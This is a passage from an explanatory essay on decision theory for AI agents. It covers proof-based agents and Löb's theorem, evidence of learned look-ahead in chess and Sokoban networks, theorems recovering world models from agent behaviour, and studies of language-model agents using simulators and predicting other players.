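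A designer can also prevent the spurious proof about the $10 bill by controlling the order of the search. Benson-Tilsen puts the highest possible payoff at the top of every action's list. If the agent could prove that it won't take the $10, it would store the highest payoff for taking it. It would then choose an action for which it had stored that payoff, and either get the payoff or make a theorem false. He proves that in his model, no other order guarantees the best action whatever the true payoffs are. He regards this method as a version of playing chicken, because the agent responds to a proof that it won't take an action by giving that action the highest score.

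The agent that Soares and Fallenstein study goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that it can prove leads to one of them. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical agent, it starts with 3, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. It finds no proof that either action leads to 3, because both players always make the same move. It then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates. This agent always gets the best outcome that arithmetic can prove one of its actions leads to. Nobody could run it, because it too needs a halting oracle, but Soares and Fallenstein accepted this because they intended it as a definition of a good choice.

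As a definition, the method has a serious flaw, because it works only for an agent that follows it. Suppose we apply it to a program that always outputs Low, when High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. We can easily prove that this program doesn't output Medium, so "Medium implies 3" is provable. If the method considers Medium before High, it recommends Medium. If the method were analysing itself, such a proof would change the output and make its own conclusion false, but here the method has no effect on the program. So we can't use it to work out what another machine should have done, as Slepnev had warned.

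The program also fails if arithmetic is too weak to prove the outcomes, which may well happen when other agents are searching for proofs about what the program will do. It also can't handle chance without some way of averaging over outcomes.

### Doing without the oracle

*Provability logic* treats "it is provable that" as a logical operator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces the field to the theorems of Gödel and Löb. If agents decide only by checking whether certain statements about each other are provable, one can write their behaviour as formulas in this logic. An ordinary computer can then work out what they do without using an oracle or listing proofs.

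*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the logic to build agents that read each other's code. A simple agent of this kind cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Suppose two such agents meet, and let P be "both cooperate". If P is provable, each agent finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. By Löb's theorem, the same theorem that cost the earlier agent $5, P is therefore provable, and both agents cooperate.

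The two agents don't need identical code, so nobody has to decide whether Clippy runs "the same algorithm" as its opponent. The agents can't be exploited, because they cooperate only if they have proved that the opponent will. But they follow a rule written for the prisoner's dilemma and don't compare payoffs.

An agent that tries the best payoffs first can also be written in this logic. It runs a series of proof searches, moving to the next only if the earlier ones fail. To prove what will happen at a later stage, it may need to know that the earlier searches found nothing, which may require assuming that the system they used is consistent. *pa 100 cannot always predict modal udt* describes an agent whose later searches use stronger axioms to deal with this, and disproves a conjecture about how the agent would behave in worlds that contain a predictor.

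With strong enough axioms, such an agent can find the best action in any single world that the logic can describe, if the payoff depends only on what the agent does. Stronger axioms also solve the puzzle about consistency, because an agent that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent can immediately prove that action 1 yields 10.

But no fixed agent can do best in every such world. For any deterministic agent X, there is a possible world that contains a copy of X and pays $5 to anyone who does what X does there and $10 to anyone who takes the other action. X always gets $5, but a program that just outputs the other action gets $10, and the payoffs don't depend on how anyone reached a decision.

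### Adding some uncertainty

People who hear about the two bills often suggest that real agents are never completely sure what they will do, since their hardware might fail. An agent that works with probabilities does need some uncertainty. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, computing its payoff conditional on taking it means dividing zero by zero. The obvious probabilistic version of playing chicken is to take any action that has probability zero, but Benson-Tilsen notes that in one framework this might raise the probability only to an infinitesimal.

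Uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left of two paths. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits and made it insane, and it would then probably do many other harmful things. The agent therefore expects going right to turn out badly, so it goes left. If this is its only reason for always going left, its reasoning is flawed.

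A stronger measure, called *epsilon-exploration*, is to make the agent take each action now and then. An agent that sometimes takes the $10 at random will learn that doing so earns $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Even then, taking an action at random may have different results from taking it habitually. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A rare random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may not think a single lapse worth punishing. The agent could learn from this that stealing is profitable. If it then stole whenever it could, the interviewer would see that in the code and wouldn't hire it.

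A commenter in the online discussion suggested having the agent take every action with some probability too small to matter in practice. Garrabrant replied with an example in which twins run the same code and each chooses between the two bills. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Let p be the probability that an agent takes the $10. The agent can prove that its twin will match it, so its payoff is 5 + 5p. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove that its twin takes the $5, so its payoff is 5 − 5p. If it takes the $5 whenever its proofs conflict, both twins take the $5, which completes the argument from Löb's theorem. The commenter answered that if each twin has its own small chance of deviating, neither can prove that they will match.

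Garrabrant's more general objection was that the proposal relies on the designer to supply the answer. If she gives the agent random bits and promises that nothing else in the world depends on them, she has already separated its action from its usual causes, as an intervention does. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about our confidence that the agent should take the $10. We imagine comparing how different agents do in the same situation, so we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which they call "most of the work".

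People take the $10 without difficulty, even though someone who knows she will take it may have absurd ideas about what would happen if she took the $5. She may think, for example, that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This belief is harmless because she still takes the $10. The formal agent's beliefs about the $10 are equally absurd, but they lead it to take the $5. Nobody has fully explained why the same thing doesn't happen to humans.

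### Logics for impossible suppositions

The fault may lie with material implication, and the agent may need a better conditional. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that proving implications is the right way to handle counterpossibles, conditionals that suppose something logically impossible, because the method fails with the program that always outputs Low. They would like to know which laws of logic would break if a program's output were different from what it actually is, but they aren't certain that the question has an answer.

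The best-known theories of counterfactuals don't help, because they make every counterpossible (a counterfactual whose "if" clause is impossible) true. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, give the example of Thomas Hobbes trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with the classical tools. On those theories, it is true that if he had succeeded, we would have been surprised, and also that if he had succeeded, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.

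Their logic divides worlds into those that obey classical logic and those that don't. Some of the classical worlds are impossible in another way, such as one where gold has atomic number 50 instead of 79. People can still reason normally about such a world, for example to argue that gold would be a metal there. In the worlds that break classical logic, any combination of statements can be true, including a statement and its negation.

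A *selection function* picks out worlds where P holds, and "if P, then Q" is true if Q holds in all of them. In a stronger version of the logic, the function must always pick at least one world, so a conditional can't be true merely because no worlds were picked. Huang and Wen prove that their axioms yield exactly the conditionals that hold in all of their models, and that an algorithm can decide which conditionals these are.

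This semantics doesn't specify an agent. The logic allows "if the agent took the $10, it would get $10" to be true and "if the agent took the $10, it would get nothing" to be false, or the reverse, depending on which worlds the selection function picks. If we treat the agent's output as a truth of logic, almost anything can be true in the worlds where it takes the $10. If we treat the output as a less basic kind of necessity, classical logic holds in those worlds, but the designer still has to specify which of them to use, and the logic provides no way to derive this from the code of agent() and world().

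*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) approaches the problem through the agent's beliefs. Many standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge, because they satisfy the conditions for Löb's theorem and also assume that whatever the agent knows is true, or at least that it never believes a contradiction. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this inconsistency. They describe what a reflective agent can consistently know and believe, but the agent would need a further rule to compute the payoff of a bill it is not going to take.

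## Trained agents that were given no procedure for looking ahead

The agents in the last section compare payoffs because a programmer wrote the comparison into their code. Most trained networks contain no such code. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and training adjusts the numbers in it to improve the outputs. If listing alternatives and predicting their payoffs helps a machine choose, training might produce a similar procedure without anyone programming it. Researchers have looked for such procedures by examining the computations inside trained networks and by proving what an agent must have learned if it performs well.

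### A chess network that plays without searching

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that works much like AlphaZero. Its policy network takes in a board position and gives every legal move a probability. The full engine uses these probabilities to guide a tree search, but the network can also play alone by processing the board once and making the most probable move. This way, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether the network works out later moves to choose the next one.

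The experiment used about 22,500 puzzles in which only one move wins. Leela finds the winning move in all of them, and a weaker version of the network doesn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network has 15 layers, and each layer has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. So if the network has worked out the rook move before playing the knight move, the numbers for h4 might contain a trace of it.

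To look for the trace, they trained a *probe*, a small model that predicts from the network's numbers where the third move will land. Its predictions were right 92 percent of the time, compared with only 15 percent for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

They then changed the numbers, using a method called *activation patching*. For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small difference that spoiled the winning move. They ran the network on the original board, but in one layer they replaced the numbers for one square with those from the spoiled board. When they did this in the tenth layer to the square where the third move would land, the odds that Leela gave the winning move typically fell by a factor of about 6.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching even the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the one altered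 to make the spoiled board and the one where the first move lands, typically reduced the odds by a factor of only 1.7.

Parts of the network called attention heads carry information between squares. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues set that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the odds of the winning move by a factor of at least 4.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had a much smaller effect.

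Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. If the third move brings a rook to h4, the rook heads could carry information about what a rook on h4 would attack. Blocking this information reduced the odds by a factor of at least 4.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles tested, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

### Reading a number and changing it

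The probe's 92 percent accuracy doesn't by itself show that Leela uses the third move. A probe can read information that a network doesn't use, just as a camera could have perfectly read the payoffs of the robot at the T-junction whose screen wasn't connected to its wheels. The probe may also be partly calculating the third move itself from numbers that only describe the present board, which is why the comparison with a random network matters.

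Patching is like swapping the robot's payoffs to see whether the wheels respond. It can also mislead, because enough damage will make any network play worse. Damage alone is an unlikely explanation here, since equally large changes did far less harm in the comparisons with other squares, connections and pieces.

So Leela's choice of a move depends on a later move that it has worked out. But Jenner and colleagues followed only the winning line in each puzzle, and they say they didn't test whether the network compares it with other lines.

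Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, went further in both respects. Cruz found traces of the line as far ahead as the seventh move, though the probe's accuracy was low by then. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, and found that altering the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other.

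This is the closest anyone has come to finding a list of alternatives in Leela. But a network with two separate pattern detectors, each favouring one move, would also switch moves if you disrupted one of the patterns. To show that Leela fits Salamon's definition, someone would have to find a predicted payoff for each line, raise the lower one, and see the network change its move. Minimax also depends on the opponent's replies, but in both studies, patching the squares where those replies would land had no clear effect of its own. Cruz's probes could still read the replies, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles.

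### Solutions that the network finds and discards

A network can compute a good move and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's final output stage to the numbers in earlier layers to find out what it would play if it stopped early. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which this method gives the winning move at an earlier layer but the full network plays a different move. They repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects.

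In 87 percent of the puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68 percent the network replaces the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, so they pushed the network's internal numbers away from features such as the safety of the king. The network then played the winning move in 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

Leela has a second output, which predicts the result of the game from a given position. In 97 percent of these puzzles, it predicts a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. A simple program that made both moves on an internal board and compared the predictions would therefore nearly always have picked the right move. The network can produce accurate "woulds" for these moves, but its choice of move doesn't depend on them.

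The last layers are still useful overall. In Sandmann and colleagues' tournament, the full network had a rating of 2268, compared with 1670 for moves taken from the second-to-last layer. A preference for safe moves is presumably right in most positions, but wrong in these.

Leela's designers put no search in the network, but they trained it to predict the moves favoured by a tree search that an earlier network had guided. Leela may have learned to look ahead because it was imitating a program that did, so it is also misleading to say that nobody gave it a way of looking ahead.

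### A network that pushes boxes

Sokoban is a cleaner case. The player has to push boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that can carry numbers over from one step to the next. They found a plan inside it that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They call the plan causal, meaning that the network's actions depend on it. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start, which training encourages and which gives it more time to compute.

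Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a network trained by *model-free* reinforcement learning. This training rewards good play but doesn't train any part of the network to predict what happens next. The network keeps several grids of numbers laid over the board, and some grids stand for directions. A high number on a square in the "right" grid means that if a box is on that square, the network will push it right.

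Suppose a box is on the third square of a corridor and its target is the sixth. The network marks the third square "right". The weights connecting the grids encode that a push to the right moves a box one square along, so the mark spreads to the fourth square. Marks also spread backwards from the target, to the fifth square and then the fourth, until the two sets of marks meet. Walls and other obstacles get negative numbers.

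The weights encode how each possible push changes a box's position, which is part of a world model that nobody programmed in. The plan is a chain of reachable squares, much like the chains a forward-chaining planner builds, except that it grows from both ends. This description gives no sign of a separate payoff for each complete plan. If there is none, the network has something like a "could" and a "would", but it may settle on a route without scoring the alternatives.

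Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Bush and colleagues (2025) as further evidence of planning in Sokoban networks. These results all concern particular networks that play board games or solve puzzles, in which a researcher knows what a plan should look like and where to search for it.

### Carrying an umbrella

One can assume that an agent performs well and try to prove what it must have learned, without examining its internals. Richens and Everitt do this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) for an agent that keeps choosing well when someone intervenes in its environment.

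The agent makes a single decision, which affects its payoff but nothing else in the environment. The rule for the payoff is known. Someone can set any variable in the environment by hand, alter it in some other fixed way, or choose at random between several such interventions. The agent learns which intervention took place, or the odds of each, and must decide without further training.

Suppose the agent must decide whether to carry an umbrella. It loses 1 point for carrying it and 4 points for getting wet, so it should carry the umbrella if the chance of rain is more than a quarter. Low air pressure makes rain more likely and also moves a barometer's needle. An investigator wants to know the probability p of rain when the pressure is low, but she can only ask the agent what it would do.

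She describes a machine that prevents rain with probability q and otherwise sets the pressure to low. If p is the chance of rain at low pressure, the overall chance of rain is (1 − q)p. The agent carries the umbrella when q is small and stops at q = 0.5. Its threshold for carrying the umbrella is a one-quarter chance of rain, so 0.5p = 0.25 and p = 0.5.

She finds that the agent never carries the umbrella when the pressure is high, so she describes a machine that *causes* rain with probability r and otherwise sets the pressure to high. The agent starts carrying the umbrella at r = 1/6. If p′ is the chance of rain at high pressure, then 1/6 + (5/6)p′ = 1/4, so p′ is 0.1. Finally, she asks about moving the barometer needle by hand. Moving it doesn't change the agent's choices, so the needle doesn't cause rain. An agent that had learned only that rain follows a low needle would carry the umbrella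 whenever she pushed the needle down, and would do badly.

Richens and Everitt prove that for almost every task of this kind, the best decisions under all such interventions determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable makes the payoff more erratic without changing its average.

The result also holds approximately if the agent makes small mistakes. If the umbrella carrier can have a regret of up to 0.1, it may stop carrying the umbrella anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, so the investigator's estimate of p could be anything from about 0.45 to 0.56. For small regrets, the worst possible error grows in proportion to the regret, and the investigator may miss weak causal links. A proof of the converse shows that an accurate enough causal model is all one needs to find low-regret decisions.

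These conditions are demanding because the agent has to cope with interventions on every variable, including ones it can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer interventions would reveal a less complete model. A more important gap for a designer interested in "would" is that the theorem doesn't cover how an agent predicts the effects of its own actions on the world. The agent's decision changes only the payoff, and the payoff rule is already known. Richens and Everitt think the theorem could be extended to cases where the decision also affects the world.

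### Betting on a door

A later theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), does concern the effects of actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that "world model" is a loose term that can refer to anything from a video generator to a policy that contains a model only implicitly. Richens, Abel and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

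The assumptions are that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, that the probabilities of moving between states never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent must have at least two actions and doesn't choose at random. Its goal may be a sequence of steps ("reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher") or a choice between sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

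To see how we can get a probability from such an agent, suppose a robot can push a heavy door, which opens on 30 percent of pushes. We don't know this figure, but we can choose a number k and give the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can ring a bell, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times, or it can flash a light, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.

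The robot can't control how often the door opens, so it is effectively betting on the result. Its first action shows which way it has bet. The table gives the chance of winning each bet.

| k | More than k openings | At most k openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 3% | ring the bell |
| 1 | 85% | 15% | ring the bell |
| 2 | 62% | 38% | ring the bell |
| 3 | 35% | 65% | flash the light |
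| 4 | 15% | 85% | flash the light |

The best robot switches from the bell to the light at k = 3, so we estimate that the door opens 3 times out of 10. We never looked inside the robot and never saw it push the door.

A robot with δ = 0.4 is allowed to do somewhat worse. At k = 2, the light wins 38 percent of the time, which is just over 60 percent of the bell's 62 percent, so this robot could switch there and lead us to an estimate of 0.2. It couldn't switch any earlier, or wait beyond k = 3. In general, the error in the estimate is at most

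√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, so the formula allows an error of about 0.14 for the best robot. With a thousand pushes, even a robot that achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate would reveal the probability to within 0.05. But the error can still be large compared with P if P is very small. A door that opens once in a thousand pushes would probably look permanently locked, and the robot wouldn't need to tell the difference.

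Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents did well on average but failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results. If such an agent's goal is to have the door open on the next step, it only has to rank pushing above pulling. It would push whether the chances of success were 30 and 10 percent or 90 and 80. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind put no useful limits on any single probability.

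An agent that can pursue many goals may also know less than one that can cope with many interventions. Suppose pressing a switch turns on a lamp and a heater in the same instant. To plan for any goal, an agent only needs to know that they come on together. It doesn't need to know whether the switch controls both or the lamp's light sets off the heater. It would need to know this to predict whether the heater will still come on after someone removes the bulb.

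### One door at a time

A single guarantee for all long goals is hard to meet because small flaws add up. If an agent's chance of completing each step is 99 percent of the best possible, its chance of completing 300 such steps in a row is only about 5 percent of the best possible. More generally, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any shortfall we allow, an imperfect agent that ignores its history will exceed it on some sufficiently long goal.

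They therefore look at one transition at a time, using only goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition. In the example, the robot now bets on whether the door will open exactly r times or exactly r + 1 times in ten pushes. Three openings are the most likely result, at 27 percent, compared with 23 percent for two and 20 percent for four, so the best robot bets on the larger number when r is below 3 and on the smaller number from r = 3 onward. It switches at r = 3 only if the door's probability of opening is between 3/11 and 4/11. Taking the midpoint, 0.318, as the estimate gives an error of at most 0.045, much less than the earlier formula allowed for the same ten pushes.

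With n pushes and δ below a half, the error is at most

( 1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P) ) / (1 − 2δ).

For our door and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.08. The guarantee holds even if the robot is very bad at everything that doesn't involve the door.

The procedure for issuing a certificate has limited use because it requires the true probability as an input. It calculates the range of probabilities consistent with the agent's bets and certifies the transition if the true probability lies within that range. Someone who already knows how often the door opens can use it to check whether the robot has learned this. Someone who doesn't know can estimate the probability from the bets, but can't use the certificate to confirm the estimate.

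### A list of answers

An agent can be capable in the sense of these theorems without imagining its options and choosing the best. Suppose an engineer works out the table above and installs only its last column in the robot. The robot then follows a list, ringing the bell if k is 0, 1 or 2 and flashing the light if k is 3 or more. If we give it the goals one by one, it switches at k = 3, and we recover the probability of 0.3 as before. Nothing in the robot predicts what the door will do or compares two bets.

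The theorem is true of this robot because the list encodes the probability. Richens and colleagues say they proved that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Here the engineer did the planning, as Salamon's builder could for Bob.

By contrast, the immediate-results agent may be a CSA with accurate payoffs, yet one can't recover any transition probabilities from its choices. So one can't judge whether an agent compares alternatives by how much of a model one can recover from its behaviour.

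The theorems still prove more than some older results that sound similar. Leonard Savage showed that if someone's choices are consistent in certain ways, we can describe them as the result of beliefs and payoffs. But Richens and colleagues point out that one might fit beliefs and payoffs to an agent that acts at random, which wouldn't mean that it had learned anything. A controller that always does the same thing, like the robot that always turned left, can satisfy Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which people often quote as showing that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. In the new theorems, the agent has to succeed at many different goals or under many interventions, and the recovered model has to be approximately true.

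To learn whether an agent consults its model, researchers have to look inside it, as the studies of Leela and Sokoban did. Richens and colleagues also warn that one way of doing this can be circular. Researchers sometimes alter a network's internal picture of the world, see its behaviour change to match, and conclude that it has a world model. But expecting the network to respond sensibly to any such change already assumes that it has a causal model. Jenner's patching seems fairly safe from this objection, because it tested whether one stored move affected the choice of another and didn't depend on the network adapting well to the change.

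### Would it act differently?

Richens and Everitt describe agents as systems that would change their behaviour if they knew that the consequences of their actions had changed. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett and on *Discovering Agents* (2022), in which Kenton and colleagues use this trait to distinguish agents from other systems.

The robot with the typed-in payoffs fails this test. If we move the charger from the left arm to the right, the robot keeps turning left. A robot that calculates its payoffs from a map passes, if somebody updates the map. The test therefore distinguishes two robots that behave identically until the charger is moved.

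The result depends on when the change happens. If the charger had been on the right from the start, the programmer would presumably have given the first robot different numbers, and it would have turned right. The robot together with its programmer would therefore pass, although the robot alone doesn't. Likewise, if we changed the rules of Sokoban before training, we would get a network that played by the new rules, but a network that was already trained might go on pushing boxes by the old ones. So whoever applies the test has to decide whether the process that built the machine counts as part of it.

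It also can't show how a machine arrives at its new behaviour. An engineer could give the robot a second list, telling it to turn right if anyone reports that the charger has moved. The robot would then respond correctly to that change without comparing anything. She would need an enormous list to cover every possible change this way, so a machine that responds correctly to many unexpected changes probably calculates its responses instead of only following a list, though this isn't proof.

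### Does good behaviour require an internal search?

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, has tried to find such a proof. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), he considers systems that robustly steer distant parts of the world into a small range of outcomes. For example, a person may get a bridge built in another city despite strikes, storms and a change of mayor. The conjecture is that any such system very likely contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching certainty as the system gets larger or better at steering. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof of the conjecture.

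For Wentworth, it isn't enough to show that a system behaves as if it had these parts. The 2025 theorem therefore doesn't solve his problem, because its model can be recovered from a list of answers. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of the world, while Wentworth wants a proof that allows for facts the agent can't see.

The parts have to be separate mechanisms. The search process takes in a goal, from a fairly wide range of possible goals, and returns a plan. The world model takes in observations and answers the search's queries. Wentworth stresses that "search" here covers more than the brute-force method of listing possible actions and evaluating the consequences of each. The colouring argument about dominoes, for instance, solves a problem without trying any arrangements. So even a proof of the conjecture wouldn't show that capable systems have to be CSAs.

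Readers proposed several counterexamples. A virus can make a whole population cough without having a plan, but it stops working once people become immune, so its steering isn't robust. A computer that runs a ready-made attack on other machines succeeds only until someone fixes the flaw it exploits. Evolution is a harder case because it keeps producing new ways around obstacles. DNA does reflect the surroundings that shaped it, but a separate world model or search is difficult to identify.

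Another reader described a program that improves a plan in small steps. At each step, it samples several possible models of the world, scores each by how well it fits the evidence, adjusts the plan towards what would work in the models that fit best, and then discards the models. In the long run, it should arrive at the same plan as a program that first builds one good model and then searches for a plan that works in it. But an investigator who inspected its memory would never find a model that represents everything it believes.

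This program would generally need more computation than the tidy one. The same reader imagined a computer that builds robots, sends them out to collect some resource, and each day makes more of the kinds that did best. The process is slow and has no obvious model or plan. To speed it up, an engineer could train the computer to predict how well a robot would do before building it, and have it search for designs with good predictions. The computer would then have an explicit world model and an explicit search, both acquired to save time. Salamon's case for building the calculation into Bob also rested on limited computation. The reader wanted a proof that the most efficient version of such a program must keep its model separate from its planning. Work on parts of the problem was still appearing in related posts in February 2026.

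## Language-model agents that can simulate before they act

To find a plan inside Leela or a Sokoban network, researchers had to decode the network's internal numbers. An agent built on a language model can write out its options in English, predict what would follow from each, and name the one it prefers. It can also call a simulator, as it might call a calculator. Such an agent looks like a could/would/should algorithm, but its options and payoffs might be what Salamon called cargo cult could/woulds, because a language model learns to write by imitating text, including text in which people weigh their options.

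### A perfect simulator that rarely helps

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested nine models that take in pictures as well as text. The models had four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole (FrozenLake), finding a target in a three-dimensional room (Navigation), moving objects with a robot arm (PrimitiveSkill), and Sokoban. The simulator was a copy of the environment in its current state. When an agent submitted moves to the simulator, the program carried them out in the copy and showed the agent up to three pictures of the result, leaving the real environment unchanged. The agents could therefore get predictions without the errors of a learned model like MuZero's.

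In one condition the agents weren't told about the simulator, in another its use was optional, and in a third their instructions required them to simulate before acting. The table gives the share of episodes that succeeded across all four tasks, and how often each agent used the simulator at least once when it was optional.

| Model | Simulator hidden | Optional | Compulsory | Episodes with use, when optional |
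|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | over 99% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

With the optional simulator, six models did worse, one did the same, and only the two GPT-5 models improved. All nine did worse when they had to use it. GPT-5's best results were on FrozenLake, where its success rate rose from 77 percent to 89 percent with the optional simulator and 91 percent with the required one. In Sokoban, its success rate rose from 6 to 14 percent with the optional simulator but was 6 percent with the required one.

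Small differences in this table may mean little. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the optional simulator in only 0.3 percent of its Navigation episodes. Yet when the simulator was available, 15.3 percent of all Navigation episodes went from failure to success, and 15.7 percent went from success to failure. Nearly all of these changes must have come from longer instructions or chance, and either could also explain GPT-5's overall gain of one point.

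Each simulation also used up one of the agent's turns, and an episode had at most 15. When GPT-4o-mini had to simulate in Navigation, it ran an average of 13.9 simulations in episodes that lasted 14.7 turns. That left less than one turn for moving, and its success rate fell from 26 to 5 percent. Qian and colleagues' figures imply that the average episode grew from 8.6 turns with the simulator hidden to 12.7 with it compulsory, which suggests that part of the loss came from running out of turns, although they don't think episode length was a main cause of the differences. The Pac-Man program that chose how long to search had learned to avoid spending too much of its time searching.

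They blame how agents choose what to simulate, interpret the result, and decide whether to act on it. They estimate that agents misuse about 15 percent of the predictions. Some agents kept revising their plans without making progress. Episodes with more simulations succeeded less often, though harder episodes may also have prompted more simulations. Agents also tended to simulate one move they already favoured, to confirm that it would work. Suppose the robot at the T-junction had a perfect simulator and used it only to check the left turn. It would correctly predict a payoff of 1, turn left, and miss the payoff of 5 on the right.

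So an agent can have an accurate "would" without comparing options. Qian and colleagues recommend that agents propose several possibilities, simulate each one, and then choose, which is close to Salamon's definition of a CSA. The instructions may also have contributed to the problem, because they described the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", which gave the agents some reason to discount correct predictions.

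### When other players move at the same time

The copied environments had no opponents. In most real decisions, an action's outcome depends partly on what other people do. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) used records from the board game Diplomacy and the betting market Polymarket to test whether language models could simulate such cases.

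In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. Players write their orders in secret, the orders take effect simultaneously, and the rules determine the next board exactly. Ni and colleagues trained two small models on 20,000 recorded cases and also tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna without further training.

The better of the two trained models, Qwen3-8B, predicted the entire next board correctly 65.1 percent of the time when it was given every player's orders. With only one player's orders, which is all an agent would have in a real game, it was right 20.8 percent of the time. GPT-6-Sol fell from 40.5 to 7.5 percent. In the rounds where armies move and fight, Qwen3-8B scored 1.8 percent with only one player's orders. A program that carried out that player's orders and left everybody else in place scored 1.9 percent.

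Requiring an exact board is strict, since one misplaced unit makes the whole prediction wrong, but more training didn't remove the difference. After training on 320,000 cases, Qwen3-8B had nearly mastered the rules of the game, predicting 93.8 percent of boards correctly when it knew all the orders. It still hadn't learned to predict the players, and its accuracy was only 24.4 percent when it didn't know all the orders.

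On Polymarket, the models predicted whether a price would fall, rise or stay the same over the next hour. Qwen3-8B was right 65.5 percent of the time when it knew all the orders and 60.2 percent when it knew only the agent's. The gap is smaller because an agent's own large order may move the price. Knowing the other traders' orders raised the smaller model's accuracy by about one percentage point when the agent placed a large order and by about 22 points when the agent did nothing.

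To choose well, an agent needs predictions for actions it may never take. A log can't be used to check these predictions, but the rules of Diplomacy can. Ni and colleagues replaced one player's recorded orders, for example by ordering all of that player's units to stay put. They worked out the next board with the other players' orders unchanged, and compared it with the board the original orders had produced. When the two boards were identical, Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference 59.6 percent of the time if it knew only the one player's orders, and 29.4 percent of the time if it knew everyone's.

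The model has to predict the other players' orders, and it may predict different ones for each option. It might then compare attacking while France retreats with defending while France advances. France wrote its orders in secret, so they should be the same in both cases. A model trained on game records may also treat a player's order as evidence of the others' plans, just as the hospital adviser treated a prescription as evidence of severe illness.

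GPT-6-Sol predicted a difference between identical boards in 40.4 percent of cases without the other players' orders and 83.3 percent with them. It predicts these differences partly because its answers vary. When the researchers repeated 17 requests, it predicted the same changes every time for only 3 of them. An agent whose predictions vary that much can prefer one option to another even when both have the same result.

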